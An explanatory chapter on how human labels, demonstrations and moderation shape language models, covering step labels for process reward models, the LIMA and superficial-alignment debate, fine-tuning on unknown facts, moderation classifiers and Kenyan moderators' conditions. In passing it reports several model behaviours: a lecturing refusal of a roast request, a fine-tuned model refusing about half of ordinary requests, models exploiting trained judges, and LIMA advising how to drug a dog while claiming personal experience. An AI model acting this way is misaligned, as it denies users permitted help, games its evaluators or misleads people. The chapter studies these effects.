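Annotators who check a solution step by step often stop at the first mistake because later steps are confusing to label. A later step can follow correctly from a wrong one and still be false. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) therefore treats the position of the first wrong step as the label for the whole solution.

A process reward model learns from such labels to score each step. It is a reward model that uses judgments of steps in place of preference comparisons. If it gives step t a probability $r_t$ of being correct, and the first wrong step is number j, the cross-entropy loss over the labelled steps is

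$$L=-\sum_{t<j}\log r_t-\log(1-r_j)$$

This adds up the loss that *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives for each step. If the model gives the first four lines probabilities of 0.98, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.80 of being correct, the total loss is 1.71, and line 4, which contains the mistake, contributes 1.61 of it. Training therefore mostly lowers that line's score. If the only label were "wrong" for the whole solution, the model would have to learn from many other examples that lines 1 to 3 were fine.

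*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known experiment on step labels, in which OpenAI collected about 800,000 labels on 75,000 model-written solutions to 12,000 maths problems. Annotators saw the correct final answer but no worked solution, so that they wouldn't favour one method. In a first phase they could write their own steps, but many solutions went on for many steps without making progress. For most of the data, annotators instead labelled finished solutions up to the first mistake. The researchers chose solutions that had a wrong final answer but a high rating from their current process reward model, because each one had to contain a mistake the model had missed.

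They used the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative". Their paper in one place uses "neutral" for ambiguous steps, such as subtly misleading ones, but the summary of the labelling instructions defines it as a correct step that makes no progress. Anyone who reuses the data has to decide whether to count "neutral" as good or bad. The researchers got the best results by counting it as good.

In the test, a model wrote many solutions to each problem and the process reward model picked one. Its picks were correct on 78.2% of 500 held-out problems and 72.9% of 234 newer exam questions. On the exam questions, a reward model trained only on whether final answers were correct scored 63.8%, and taking the most common answer scored 61.3%.

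The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a fairer comparison with smaller models and identical solutions. Step labels gave better results at every data size. Human labels would have cost too much, so the large process reward model supplied the labels instead, and the comparison therefore tested a model's imitation of human labels. An earlier study by Uesato and colleagues had found the two methods about equal on primary-school maths. Lightman and colleagues attributed that result mainly to the earlier study's smaller number of step labels.

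Since then researchers have mostly looked for ways to avoid paying people to label steps. To build Math-Shepherd, an influential dataset, researchers cut each solution off after each step and had a model finish it several times, as *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) explains. If six of eight attempts reach the right answer, the step scores 0.75. But this score measures how likely the model is to succeed from that point, so a wrong step scores well if the model often corrects the mistake later, and a correct step scores badly if the rest of the problem is too hard for the model.

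*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reports that automatic step labels can be worse than judgments by people or language models, but that keeping only the labels on which methods agree helps. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) instead corrects doubtful labels during training, partly by using the reward model's own confidence. This improved the detection of wrong steps by up to 27 points on F1, a score that counts both misses and false alarms. Finishing every solution many times also takes a lot of computing. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) cuts time and computing by more than 80% by measuring how each step changes the probability a model gives to the right answer compared with wrong ones.

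Some newer methods need no step labels. One derives step scores from final answers alone. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses a program to check each step, because a model can learn to exploit a trained judge model. This works only where a program can define a valid step. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* notes that even the best process reward models do poorly outside maths, particularly on commonsense reasoning, where such checks are hard to write.

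According to Zheng and colleagues, human step labels are still often used as starting data for automatic methods and as a standard for testing them, and one method uses annotators only for steps where the automatic signals are uncertain.

### When a model proposes the label

Checking a label usually takes less time than making one. ImageNet's team took advantage of this by having one worker draw a box around an object, a second check the box and a third look for objects without one. Now a model often produces the first labels and people correct them.

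*Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) applies this approach to the steps of a data analysis. One model labelled the steps and explained the errors it found. Experts checked the explanations, and a second model used them as worked examples when it assigned the final labels. The experts' corrections therefore affected far more steps than the experts could have read, and any mistake they missed would have too.

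Kakkar and colleagues first had eight annotators label the 691 sentences and settle their disagreements. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 then labelled the full set of 56,931 sentences, using some of the annotators' labels as examples. This cost $22.38, or about 0.04 cents per sentence. Because the annotators worked first, the model's labels couldn't influence theirs, but the annotators' labels make up only about 1% of the total.

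People who see a suggestion first may accept it too easily. Tsipras and colleagues came close to testing this. They gathered about 14 possible labels for each photo, from ImageNet and ten image models. Annotators saw these one at a time and judged whether the photo contained the object, as ImageNet's workers had. For nearly 40% of photos, they accepted another label at least as often as ImageNet's. Even when a photo seemed to show a single object, they often accepted as many as ten labels for it. Annotators who saw the likeliest labels side by side and had to choose among them selected far fewer.

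Lack of expertise explains part of this, since few people can tell ImageNet's 24 terrier breeds apart. But how the question was asked clearly mattered too. The experiment had no group that named objects without suggestions, so it can't show how much a suggestion changes the answers people would otherwise give. The labels also came without explanations, and explanations might make a language model's mistakes either more persuasive or easier to spot.

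A developer could measure how much the model's suggestions influence annotators on its own data by hiding the suggestion for a random sample of items. If annotators approve the model's suggestion of "dosing question" for the child who won't wake up properly, but choose "emergency" when they see no suggestion, their checking is missing some of the most dangerous errors.

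## What does a model learn from answers written by people?

Someone who writes a demonstration produces a whole answer for the model to imitate, while an annotator who labels a message picks from a fixed list. The model can learn anything in the written answer, including habits the guidelines don't cover.

### From a written answer to a change in the model

The writer gets a prompt, or makes one up, and writes the best answer they can under the guidelines. The training program joins the prompt and the answer into one text z of T tokens and adjusts the weights to lower the loss

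$$L(\theta)=-\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t\,\log P_\theta(z_t\mid z_{<t})$$

Here $m_t$ is 0 for the prompt's tokens and 1 for the answer's. If $m_t$ were 1 for every token, this would be the pretraining formula with the sign reversed. Each answer token's prediction still depends on the prompt, but training doesn't teach the model to write messages like the user's. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat models, describes this method.

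A parent who gave her four-year-old paracetamol two hours ago asks whether she can give more. One writer might answer, "Not yet. Wait until at least four hours after the last dose." Another might write, "I'm sorry she's poorly. It's a bit too soon, so please wait until four hours have passed since the last dose, and check the strength on the bottle. If she becomes hard to wake or you're worried about her, call a doctor straight away."

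Both answers give the right interval. Training on the first makes the model more likely to open with "Not" and to stop after the word "dose", because it raises the probability there of a special token that ends the answer. Training on the second makes the model more likely to open with "I'm" and to continue after "dose" by mentioning the bottle and the doctor. Training on a few hundred answers by the second writer would probably make the model more sympathetic, wordier and more cautious on other subjects too.

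The second answer is also nearly four times as long, so if every answer token counts equally, it has nearly four times the influence. The word "four" matters most for the child's safety, but the loss gives it no more weight than "poorly".

When a dataset mixes the two writers' answers, the model learns roughly how common each style is, so two parents who ask the same question may get quite different replies. Similarly, Meta's *Llama 2* paper reports that even proficient annotators vary a lot in how they write, and that the model learns this variation, including the badly written answers.

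One of the report's sample demonstrations shows how much a writer can decide. The prompt asks for a brutal roast with swearing. The writer refused, called hurting someone's feelings "never acceptable" and suggested constructive feedback instead. Another writer might have told a few rude jokes. A model trained on the first answer learns to lecture as well as refuse.

### How many demonstrations does a model need?

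By early 2023, some collections of demonstrations had millions of examples. OpenAI had used about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a model on 1,000 demonstrations, with no reinforcement learning afterwards.

The researchers fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model. Most of their examples were existing text: 400 answers from the Stack Exchange forums, 200 wikiHow articles, 150 stories from Reddit and 50 items from an older dataset. From Stack Exchange, they took highly rated answers and dropped any that were very short, very long or in the first person. They wrote the other 200 answers themselves in a uniform tone, often acknowledging the question before answering it.

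Zhou and colleagues tested the result by showing crowd workers 300 prompts, each with an answer from LIMA and one from another model. The workers rated LIMA's answer at least as good in 65% of cases against OpenAI's DaVinci003, 58% against Google's Bard, 46% against Claude and 43% against GPT-4. These figures include ties, so the workers preferred GPT-4's answer in the other 57% of cases. Team members wrote 230 of the test prompts. A separate group of team members wrote training examples, but Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the two groups had been in close contact.

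Further experiments used a smaller model, whose answers ChatGPT graded from 1 to 6. Filtering the Stack Exchange data for quality raised the average grade by half a point. More varied prompts also raised it, but up to 16 times as much data of the same kind did not. Adding 30 conversations to the 1,000 single answers raised the share of excellent replies in conversation from 45% to 76%, though the test had only ten chats.

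Only 13 of LIMA's thousand training examples showed how to turn down a harmful request, and the model responded safely to 6 of 10 test prompts with malicious intent. When someone asked how to drug a neighbour's barking dog, it recommended an antihistamine and wrote that it had used the drug on dogs itself.

*Llama 2*, published two months later, reported a similar experience on a larger scale. Meta's team got better results when it replaced millions of examples from other sources with fewer, more carefully written ones from its vendors, and it stopped collecting them at 27,540. The choice of vendor markedly affected the finished model. The team then compared 180 human-written answers with the model's own and was surprised to find that the model's were often competitive. It concluded that annotators' time might be better spent comparing answers than writing them.

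### Do demonstrations teach more than style?

Zhou and colleagues explained their result with what they called the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis. On this view, a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and fine-tuning teaches it which style and format to use with people. If so, the nurse's demonstration teaches the model to state the four-hour rule, which it had already learned in pretraining.

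*A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites evidence that fine-tuning mostly shifts a model's predictions for stylistic tokens. A careful prompt can get a pretrained model to follow instructions with no change to its weights. *It's All Training* (2026) describes small models that learned to follow instructions during pretraining, because their developers had included examples of instruction-following in a fully synthetic pretraining corpus. Comparable models pretrained on ordinary text couldn't produce valid multiple-choice answers until they were fine-tuned. After about 140,000 fine-tuning examples, they had learned the format but still scored 11 to 17 points lower than the models trained on synthetic text, so most of that gap seems to come from pretraining.

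The best evidence against the hypothesis comes from tasks with right answers. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned one Llama 3 model on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 school maths problems with worked solutions. On a maths test, the first got 14.7% right and the second 46.5%. Yet GPT-4o, comparing the two models' answers with LIMA's comparison prompt, chose the LIMA-trained model 84.4% of the time. This is a serious problem for LIMA's evidence, which rests largely on such judgments, although the judge here was a model and LIMA's main test used people.

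They also sorted the mistakes. Format errors levelled off after about 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling as the data grew. Accuracy P followed a power law in the number of examples D:

$$P\propto D^{1/b}$$

With b = 5, for instance, doubling the data would raise accuracy from 40% to about 46%. All three researchers did this work at Scale AI, which sells data and so benefits if more data helps, but the experiments use public datasets that others can check.

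Part of the dispute is over what counts as having a capability. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, propose measuring how much information someone must add to a model before it performs well. For a task T, a target score δ and a model with weights θ, they define

$$C(T_\delta\mid\theta)=\min_{P}\{\text{len}(P):\text{score}_T(P_\theta)\ge\delta\}$$

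This measure is the length of the shortest program that reaches the target performance when it can use the model. The program might contain compressed fine-tuning examples, a small set of weight changes or just a prompt. Nobody can compute the true minimum, so the researchers looked for short programs that worked. On some tasks, 151 kilobytes, about the size of 25,000 words of plain text, was enough for strong performance.

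But getting the best performance from a model that had only been pretrained could take megabytes or even gigabytes. After post-training (all later training), the same performance took several orders of magnitude less. So pretraining seems to make good performance possible, and later training makes it much easier to get. Whether that counts as "superficial" depends on where one draws the line, which Vergara-Browne and colleagues decline to do.

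The number of demonstrations a developer needs depends on what they're for. A hundred good examples may be enough to teach a model how to lay out an answer, but a developer who wants to improve its maths through fine-tuning will probably need thousands.

### How a correct answer can teach a model to make things up

Suppose the nurse adds that the usual infant liquid contains 120 mg of paracetamol in every 5 ml. She is right, and a reviewer would approve the answer. But if the model didn't learn that figure in pretraining, the example trains it to state a precise strength without a basis. It might then invent an equally precise figure for another medicine.

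In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of such examples on PaLM 2-S, a Google model. They first checked which factual questions the model could already answer correctly. They asked each question with ten different sets of worked examples, and for each set they took the model's top answer and 16 random samples. If none of these was right, they classed the fact as unknown. One such fact was that Benedict is in Hubbard County, for which the model's answers included Louisiana and New Mexico.

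They then built fine-tuning sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested the models on facts that were in none of the sets. The models learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Early in training, the unknown examples did little harm, because the models hadn't learned most of them yet. The damage came later:

| Fine-tuning set | Test accuracy, training stopped early | Test accuracy, all examples learned |
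|---|---|---|
| Half known, half unknown | 43.0% | 38.8% |
| All unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% |

With the all-unknown set, accuracy on facts that the original model had reliably got right fell from 95.6% to 55.8% between the two points. Across all the sets, a simple equation predicted test accuracy quite well:

$$\text{accuracy}\approx 36.9+7.3\,k-8.3\,u$$

Here k is the share of the whole set made up of known examples the model has learned so far, and u is the same share for unknown examples. When half the set is known and half unknown, learning all the known examples adds about 3.7 points, and learning all the unknown ones subtracts about 4.2.

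Removing the unknown examples, or replacing their answers with "I don't know", prevented most of the damage. With the replacement answers, the fully trained half-and-half model answered 55.6% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Out of every 100 questions, it got about 34 right and 21 wrong and left 44 unanswered, while the model trained on the original answers got 39 right and 61 wrong. Most people would surely prefer the model that sometimes says "I don't know" for questions about medicine.

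Training only on the facts the model knew best gave 40.5% accuracy, while training on facts it got right only some of the time gave 43.6%. This also bears on the style dispute because the format was identical, so the choice of facts must have affected how well the model used what it already knew.

It is less clear why unknown facts have this effect. The usual explanation is that the model copies a habit of answering whether or not it knows. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) found the same decline in newer Qwen and Llama models, about 15 points on facts the models had known. They attribute it instead to interference between similar facts. When they taught a model invented facts about made-up places with realistic names, it began to make mistakes about real cities. When the places had random codes for names, it forgot almost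 nothing, even after a million new facts. A general habit of guessing should have harmed the model's existing knowledge in both cases.

This is good evidence about forgetting, but Kaplan and colleagues count only wrong answers to questions the model used to get right. Their measure would not detect an increase in made-up answers about things the model never knew. Both explanations could therefore be true. The researchers could limit the forgetting to about 2 points by penalising the model when its predictions moved too far from those of an earlier copy.

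Short factual questions are also very different from the nurse's full reply. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) used 3,468 longer answers that volunteers had written for the OpenAssistant project. They split each answer into separate claims and tested a Qwen model on them before fine-tuning it. The model couldn't reliably recall about a fifth of the claims that required knowledge. Another model then rewrote the answers to leave out those claims, or replaced an answer with a refusal if too little was left.

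The Qwen model trained on the rewritten answers wrote biographies in which Wikipedia supported 56.2% of claims, compared with 36.0% for the model trained on the original answers. But it also refused 252 of 500 requests, compared with 4, and made about half as many supported claims in total. Much of the gain therefore came from refusing requests, mostly about people on whom the other model had made things up.

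A reviewer can check whether an answer is true but can't tell from the text whether a particular model has already learned the facts in it, which makes quality control harder. A demonstration that is harmless for a large model could harm a small one.

### Who writes the demonstrations now

Lambert describes early post-training as built around carefully written human answers. Apart from preference comparisons, he writes, human data is now used mainly for prompts and tasks at the limit of what models can do.

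Open models differ in how far they have moved away from human-written answers. *PLLuM* (Kocoń, Piasecki and colleagues, 2025), a report on a family of Polish models, divides its 77,000 custom instructions into "organic", "synthetic" and "converted" ones, and so still treats human writing as a separate category. At the other extreme, *It's All Training* put model-written examples into pretraining itself. Some approaches are mixed. For LIMA, researchers edited forum posts by hand to sound like an assistant, and Becker and colleagues had a model edit answers written by people.

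Cost is an obvious reason for the change. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) put the price of a human-labelled example at about $1.30 and a model-made one at 1 to 2 cents. Each example was a pair of answers with a preference label, and they fine-tuned on the preferred answer before training on the comparison. Paying a paediatrician to write a full reply would cost far more than $1.30, so the price gap is probably wider for expert demonstrations.

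Models also now learn through reinforcement learning some of what they used to learn from demonstrations. In experiments with a model of about a billion parameters, *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) found that a minimal set of demonstrations could teach the form of an answer and that reinforcement learning then improved the reasoning. If that holds for larger models, developers need fewer worked solutions from people, at least in subjects where a program can check the result.

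## How does content moderation work shape a model?

Moderation labels mostly help a developer keep harmful text away from the model or the people who use it, whereas a demonstration gives the model an answer to imitate. A moderator reads a passage or looks at an image, decides which kind of harm it contains, if any, and often records how severe it is. Some moderators label material gathered for training, while others review conversations that a program has flagged in a finished product.

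### Where the labels go

Moderators label a sample of text, and a classifier trained on their labels removes harmful text from the rest of the pretraining data. A similar classifier can screen users' messages and the model's answers. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, reports that OpenAI confirmed that labels from workers in Kenya contributed to a detector built into ChatGPT and to the company's efforts to remove toxic text from training data.

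Moderators' labels also help teach models to refuse requests. A developer can pair prompts that moderators marked as harmful with written refusals and use the pairs in supervised fine-tuning. If moderators treat questions like "How much paracetamol would be dangerous for a four-year-old?" as requests for help with poisoning, the model may learn to refuse to help a parent whose child has just drunk a bottle of it.

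Other judgments affect a user's account. In August 2025 OpenAI said in *Helping people when they need it most* that a small team reviews conversations in which users seem to be planning to harm others. The reviewers can ban accounts, and if they find an imminent threat of serious physical harm, OpenAI may refer the case to the police. At the time it was not referring self-harm cases to the police.

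Filtering the training data and teaching refusals both affect the model's weights, but screening and account bans don't. A developer can loosen a screening filter quickly because the model doesn't need retraining. Undoing learned refusals takes further training, and experiments by O'Brien and colleagues suggest that restoring knowledge filtered out of pretraining takes much more.

### How OpenAI built a moderation classifier

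Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, describe OpenAI's moderation system as it was in 2022. It had five main categories:

| Category | What the system should flag | What it should let through |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | Erotic content, depictions of illegal sexual acts, anything sexual involving minors | Medical and sex-education material |
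| Hateful content | Derogatory stereotypes, threats or calls for violence against a group | Neutral mentions of a group, or a hateful remark quoted in order to comment on it |
| Violence | Threats, support for violence, extremely graphic violence | Neutral depictions in context |
| Self-harm | Graphic descriptions or support | No separate level |
| Harassment | Content that may torment or annoy people in real life | No separate level |

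Sexual, hateful and violent content also had levels of severity, and the classifier gave a separate score for the worst level of each. Markov and colleagues report that dividing the categories this way made annotators disagree less. A post that urges parents to double a dose of medicine fits none of the five categories, so even a perfect version of this system would have let it through. Some newer lists are longer. The list in *ProGuard* (2025), which describes a safeguard for text and images, includes a category for false claims presented as facts, which would probably cover the post.

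Outside annotators labelled the text, and OpenAI's own auditors checked some of it. The two groups met regularly to review cases they disagreed on, and the team then added definitions and examples to the guidelines.

Finding enough harmful text to label was harder. Only 0.04% of the user prompts that OpenAI sampled involved self-harm, so random sampling alone would have produced few examples. The team therefore used active learning, in which the current model helps choose what people label next. The model scored a large random sample of real messages, with personal information masked. Annotators then received some messages picked at random, some with high scores for harm, and some with scores near 0.5, where the model was least certain.

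To test this, the researchers started two models on the same 6,000 public examples and ran three rounds of training. In each round they added about 2,000 newly labelled messages from a pool of 500,000, chosen by active learning for one model and at random for the other. Self-harm appeared in 1.85% of the actively chosen messages and 0.09% of the random ones, or about 37 and two messages per 2,000. The model trained on the actively chosen messages also improved more in every category.

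Active learning makes better use of annotators' time but exposes them to far more harmful text. About 3 in 100 randomly chosen messages had at least one harmful label, compared with about 40 in 100 of those chosen by active learning. Markov and colleagues don't discuss how this affects the annotators.

Labels on public text were a poor substitute for labels on users' messages. On OpenAI's own traffic, a classifier trained on about 159,000 public and synthetic examples scored 0.09 for self-harm, and adding 60,000 labelled messages from OpenAI's products raised the score to 0.62. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if the classifier ranks every harmful message above every harmless one. Users' messages were much longer than most public examples and often contained worked examples for the language model to follow.

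Synthetic text was still useful at the start, when the team had almost nothing to label. GPT-3 wrote posts about self-harm from templates that specified details such as the narrator's age and the writing level. But the classifier got worse when the team later added unchecked synthetic examples, twice as many as the labelled ones.

How well a classifier scores also depends on whose definition of harm the test uses. OpenAI's model did better than Perspective API, an older toxicity detector from Google's Jigsaw unit, on hateful text labelled under OpenAI's categories (0.80 against 0.69). Perspective did better at detecting "toxic" comments in Jigsaw's own dataset (0.98 against 0.93).

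Newer classifiers have to judge kinds of text that barely existed in 2022, such as a model's reasoning. Kakkar and colleagues cite evidence that Meta's LlamaGuard-4 and OpenAI's moderation service lose up to 20 F1 points when they judge reasoning instead of final answers. Reasoning often mentions a harmful topic innocently, or alternates between caution and compliance. In Kakkar and colleagues' own dataset, made up only of reasoning that other researchers had judged at least partly harmful, about 31% of the sentences were neutral or cautious. Existing detectors also did much worse when they had to distinguish many specific behaviours, though fine-tuning on the labelled sentences helped substantially.

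### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose users send 1,000,000 messages, of which 0.5% are harmful. A filter catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It therefore flags 4,750 of the 5,000 harmful messages and misses 250. It also flags 9,950 of the 995,000 harmless ones, so only 32% of its 14,700 flags are correct.

This share is called precision. If a fraction π of messages is harmful, and the filter flags a fraction r of those and f of the harmless ones, then

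$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi r}{\pi r+(1-\pi)f}$$

The result depends heavily on π. If the same filter were used only to detect self-harm, for which OpenAI measured a π of 0.04%, 380 flags would be right and 9,996 wrong, a precision below 4%.

This problem is hard to see from overall accuracy because harmful messages are rare. The filter above sorts 98.98% of messages correctly, but a program that never flagged anything would get 99.5% right. Markov and colleagues found random audits of their annotators nearly useless for the same reason, since an annotator who marked everything harmless would agree with the auditor almost every time. In each category, they instead audited ten examples that annotators had marked as harmful and ten that the model had scored as probably harmful.

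A developer can get fewer wrong flags by raising the threshold score for a flag. Suppose a higher threshold catches 80% of the harmful messages and wrongly flags 0.2% of the others:

| | Original threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages caught | 4,750 | 4,000 |
| Harmful messages missed | 250 | 1,000 |
| Harmless messages flagged | 9,950 | 1,990 |
| Precision | 32% | 67% |

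The higher threshold spares almost 8,000 people a needless refusal and lets 750 more harmful messages through. To choose between them, the developer has to decide how bad each mistake is. If a missed harm costs $c_m$, a wrong flag costs $c_w$, and p is the probability that a message is harmful, flagging it is worthwhile when $p\,c_m>(1-p)\,c_w$. The best threshold is therefore

$$t=\frac{c_w}{c_w+c_m}$$

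If missing a harmful message is 19 times as bad as flagging a harmless one, the filter should flag any message with more than a 5% probability of being harmful. This assumes the filter's probabilities are accurate, so that about one in 20 messages with a score of 5% is harmful.

The same classifier may need a different threshold for each use. Wrongly deleting one page from a pretraining dataset does almost no damage, unless the filter keeps deleting pages of the same kind. But wrongly banning a user may take away a tool they need for work.

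A single flag is particularly weak grounds for a ban. If each harmless message had an independent 1% chance of being wrongly flagged, someone who sent 200 would have an 87% chance of getting at least one wrong flag. But the mistakes won't be independent. A crime novelist or a poisons nurse will probably get many wrong flags and most other people none, so even repeated flags may only reflect what someone writes about.

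Human reviewers can correct some of these mistakes, but reviewing 14,700 flags at two minutes each would take 490 hours. Reviewers also can't always tell what a user meant, because a worried parent and a poisoner could ask about paracetamol in the same words.

### Whose idea of harm does the model learn?

A classifier can learn to associate harm with the people whom harmful posts attack. An early version of OpenAI's classifier rated the phrase "black women." as hateful with high confidence. It also misjudged "all immigrants.", which appeared in 21 training examples, 17 of them labelled as harmful. To correct such errors, the team wrote templates like "[subject] is selfish" and filled them with either a group of people or an object, such as a black blanket. The model then had to learn that neither an insult nor the mention of a group is enough to make a text hateful. These examples raised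 its performance score on hateful content from 0.42 to 0.55, but the word "gay" could still increase the hate score it gave a text.

Dialect causes a similar problem, partly because of the labels themselves. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) examined two widely used sets of labelled tweets. A classifier trained on one of them wrongly marked about 46% of inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with about 9% of those in English more typical of white Americans. The researchers used software to infer each tweet's dialect from its words, so the groups are approximate, but the gap is too large to dismiss for that reason.

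In one study, researchers had crowd workers label the same tweets under different instructions. Workers were less likely to call a tweet in African American English offensive if the researchers had told them its likely dialect or asked them to think about the author's likely race, so the instructions must have changed the labels. That is encouraging for developers, who can rewrite their guidelines far more easily than they can change who applies for the work.

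Toxicity ratings also seem to vary with annotators' beliefs. For *Annotators with Attitudes* (2022), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues asked 641 people to rate 15 posts. More conservative participants, and those who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs, were less likely to rate anti-Black posts as toxic but more likely to rate posts in African American English that way. These are associations, so they don't prove that the beliefs caused the ratings.

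*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) examines this effect in language models. The researchers used several methods to make GPT-2 less toxic, then measured how well it predicted different kinds of text. Its predictions worsened more for African American English and for text that mentioned minority groups than for other text. The methods relied on toxicity labels that linked this language with harm, so the model learned to avoid the dialect along with the abuse. GPT-2 is very old, and the size of the effect may be quite different in current models.

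Most datasets record only one final label per item, which hides who disagreed. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) built the DICES dataset to preserve that information. In one part, 123 American raters from a range of racial and ethnic groups each judged the same 350 conversations with a chatbot. In another, 173 raters from the United States and India judged 990 conversations, with many raters for each.

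Suppose 28 of 40 raters in one group call a reply unsafe, but only 18 of 60 in another group do. That is 46 of 100 raters, so a majority vote labels the reply safe, even though 70% of the first group called it unsafe. Training on the share of unsafe votes instead of the majority label would keep some of that disagreement, but the larger group would still have more influence, and the developer would still have to decide when to block the reply.

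Detailed guidelines make annotators more consistent. Kakkar and colleagues' two groups of annotators scored 0.74 and 0.80 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. But the researchers hired only the eight of 12 candidates who passed a test on applying their categories. The high agreement is good evidence that the definitions were clear, but much weaker evidence that other people would classify content the same way. Precise rules also move much of the judgment from the annotators to whoever writes the guidelines. Markov and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI's categories were designed around mostly American data, and that only about 5% of the training examples were not in English.

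### The workers at Sama

The best-documented case of moderation work for a language model is OpenAI's contract with Sama, the outsourcing company whose staff Muldoon and colleagues interviewed. From November 2021, OpenAI sent Sama tens of thousands of passages, some of which described child sexual abuse, murder, torture or suicide in graphic detail. About three dozen workers in Kenya labelled the passages, split into teams for sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. Perrigo interviewed four of the workers and reviewed payslips and hundreds of pages of internal documents.

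OpenAI agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour, and Perrigo found that the workers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour. The minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was then $1.52 an hour. The most junior workers earned a basic salary of about $170 a month, plus about $70 because the material was explicit. Sama said workers earned $1.46 to $3.74 an hour after tax, and that OpenAI's fee also covered infrastructure, benefits, team leaders and quality checks.

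The two sides disagree even more about the workload. Three workers told Perrigo that Sama expected them to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama said it was 70. A worker would have just over two minutes per passage at 250, and nearly eight at 70. Some passages were well over 1,000 words long and would take most people at least four minutes to read, so workers would have had to skim some of them to meet the higher quota.

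Some passages would have been hard to label even with more time. In one explicit story, a character was raped but later began to respond willingly. The worker labelling it asked OpenAI's researchers whether that counted as sexual violence, but the document Perrigo saw contains no reply.

All four workers described lasting psychological harm. One had recurring visions of a scene of sexual abuse he had read about. The workers found the counselling rare and unhelpful, and one said managers had repeatedly refused requests for individual sessions. Sama replied that licensed therapists were available at any time, individually or in groups. OpenAI said Sama was responsible for pay and mental health support. It also said it had understood that workers could refuse tasks without penalty and that there were limits on their exposure.

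Other former workers have since given similar accounts. The Standard's *Parliament told to investigate AI firm working conditions* reports that Kings Korodi described dreaming about what he had read and buying antidepressants. Richard Mathenge told TIME that he and his colleagues "were dealing with serious trauma". These accounts come from a handful of people, and nobody has published a clinical assessment of the whole group, so the pay is better documented than the harm. Still, the accounts are consistent, and nightmares are an unsurprising result of reading about child abuse for months.

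The work ended eight months early, and there are several explanations. Sama told Perrigo that it cancelled the work after OpenAI asked it to collect images in some illegal categories. One billing document listed 1,400 images, for which OpenAI paid $787.50. Some carried OpenAI's label for child sexual abuse. OpenAI said it had never wanted such images and had not opened them, and it blamed a miscommunication. Workers remembered their managers blaming an article about Sama's moderation of Facebook. Sama also said it wanted to concentrate on labelling images for computer vision, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Most of the workers moved to projects without the $70 bonus and others lost their jobs, so their income fell when their exposure to the material ended.

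In July 2023, Mathenge and three others asked Kenya's National Assembly to investigate Sama, similar companies and the labour ministry, according to Citizen Digital's *Kenyan moderators behind ChatGPT want parliament to probe OpenAI, Sama over exploitation*. They also asked for the law to treat exposure to harmful content as an occupational hazard. Parliament doesn't appear to have published any findings.

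Moderators had already sued in 2022 and in March 2023, but over Sama's moderation of Facebook, not its work for OpenAI. Meta, Facebook's owner, argued that it couldn't be sued in Kenya because it had no operations there and didn't employ the moderators. TRT World's *Meta can be sued over poor working conditions* reports that the Court of Appeal rejected that argument in September 2024. The moderators want $1.6 billion, according to the Associated Press' *Former Meta contractor Sama to lay off more than 1,000 workers* (2026). In April 2026 the labour court ordered a Meta executive to appear for cross-examination. allAfrica's *Court Backs Facebook Moderators in Case Against Meta, Sama* presents this as a victory for the moderators, but it was a procedural order, not a final judgment. Radio Generation's *184 former Facebook moderators take Meta labour dispute to court* (2026) reports that the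 case was back in court on 19 October.

Three weeks later, *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2026) reported that Sama was winding down and selling its assets. That may make it harder for moderators to collect compensation from Sama, which makes the question of Meta's liability more important. On 17 November, *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026) reported that The Oversight Lab, a human rights organisation, was calling for compensation and tighter regulation of outsourcing.

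Koebler (2026) reports in *'AI Is African Intelligence'* that Kenyan workers still do low-paid training and moderation work for AI companies, even after Sama's withdrawal. Some of the harm looks preventable. Stanford HAI's *Exploring the Complex Ethical Challenges of Data Annotation* (2024) describes a crowd worker who unexpectedly had to classify images of suicide, with no guidance and no chance to consent. The students behind that project recommend telling workers in advance what a task contains, letting them move to less toxic work and blurring graphic images. Blurring wouldn't have helped with most of what OpenAI sent to Sama, which was text that workers had to read in order to label.

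## How do preference ratings train a model?

In RLHF, a reward model learns from raters' choices, and its scores then train the main model. The method can teach a model things that people recognise but can't easily write down as rules.

### Why raters compare answers

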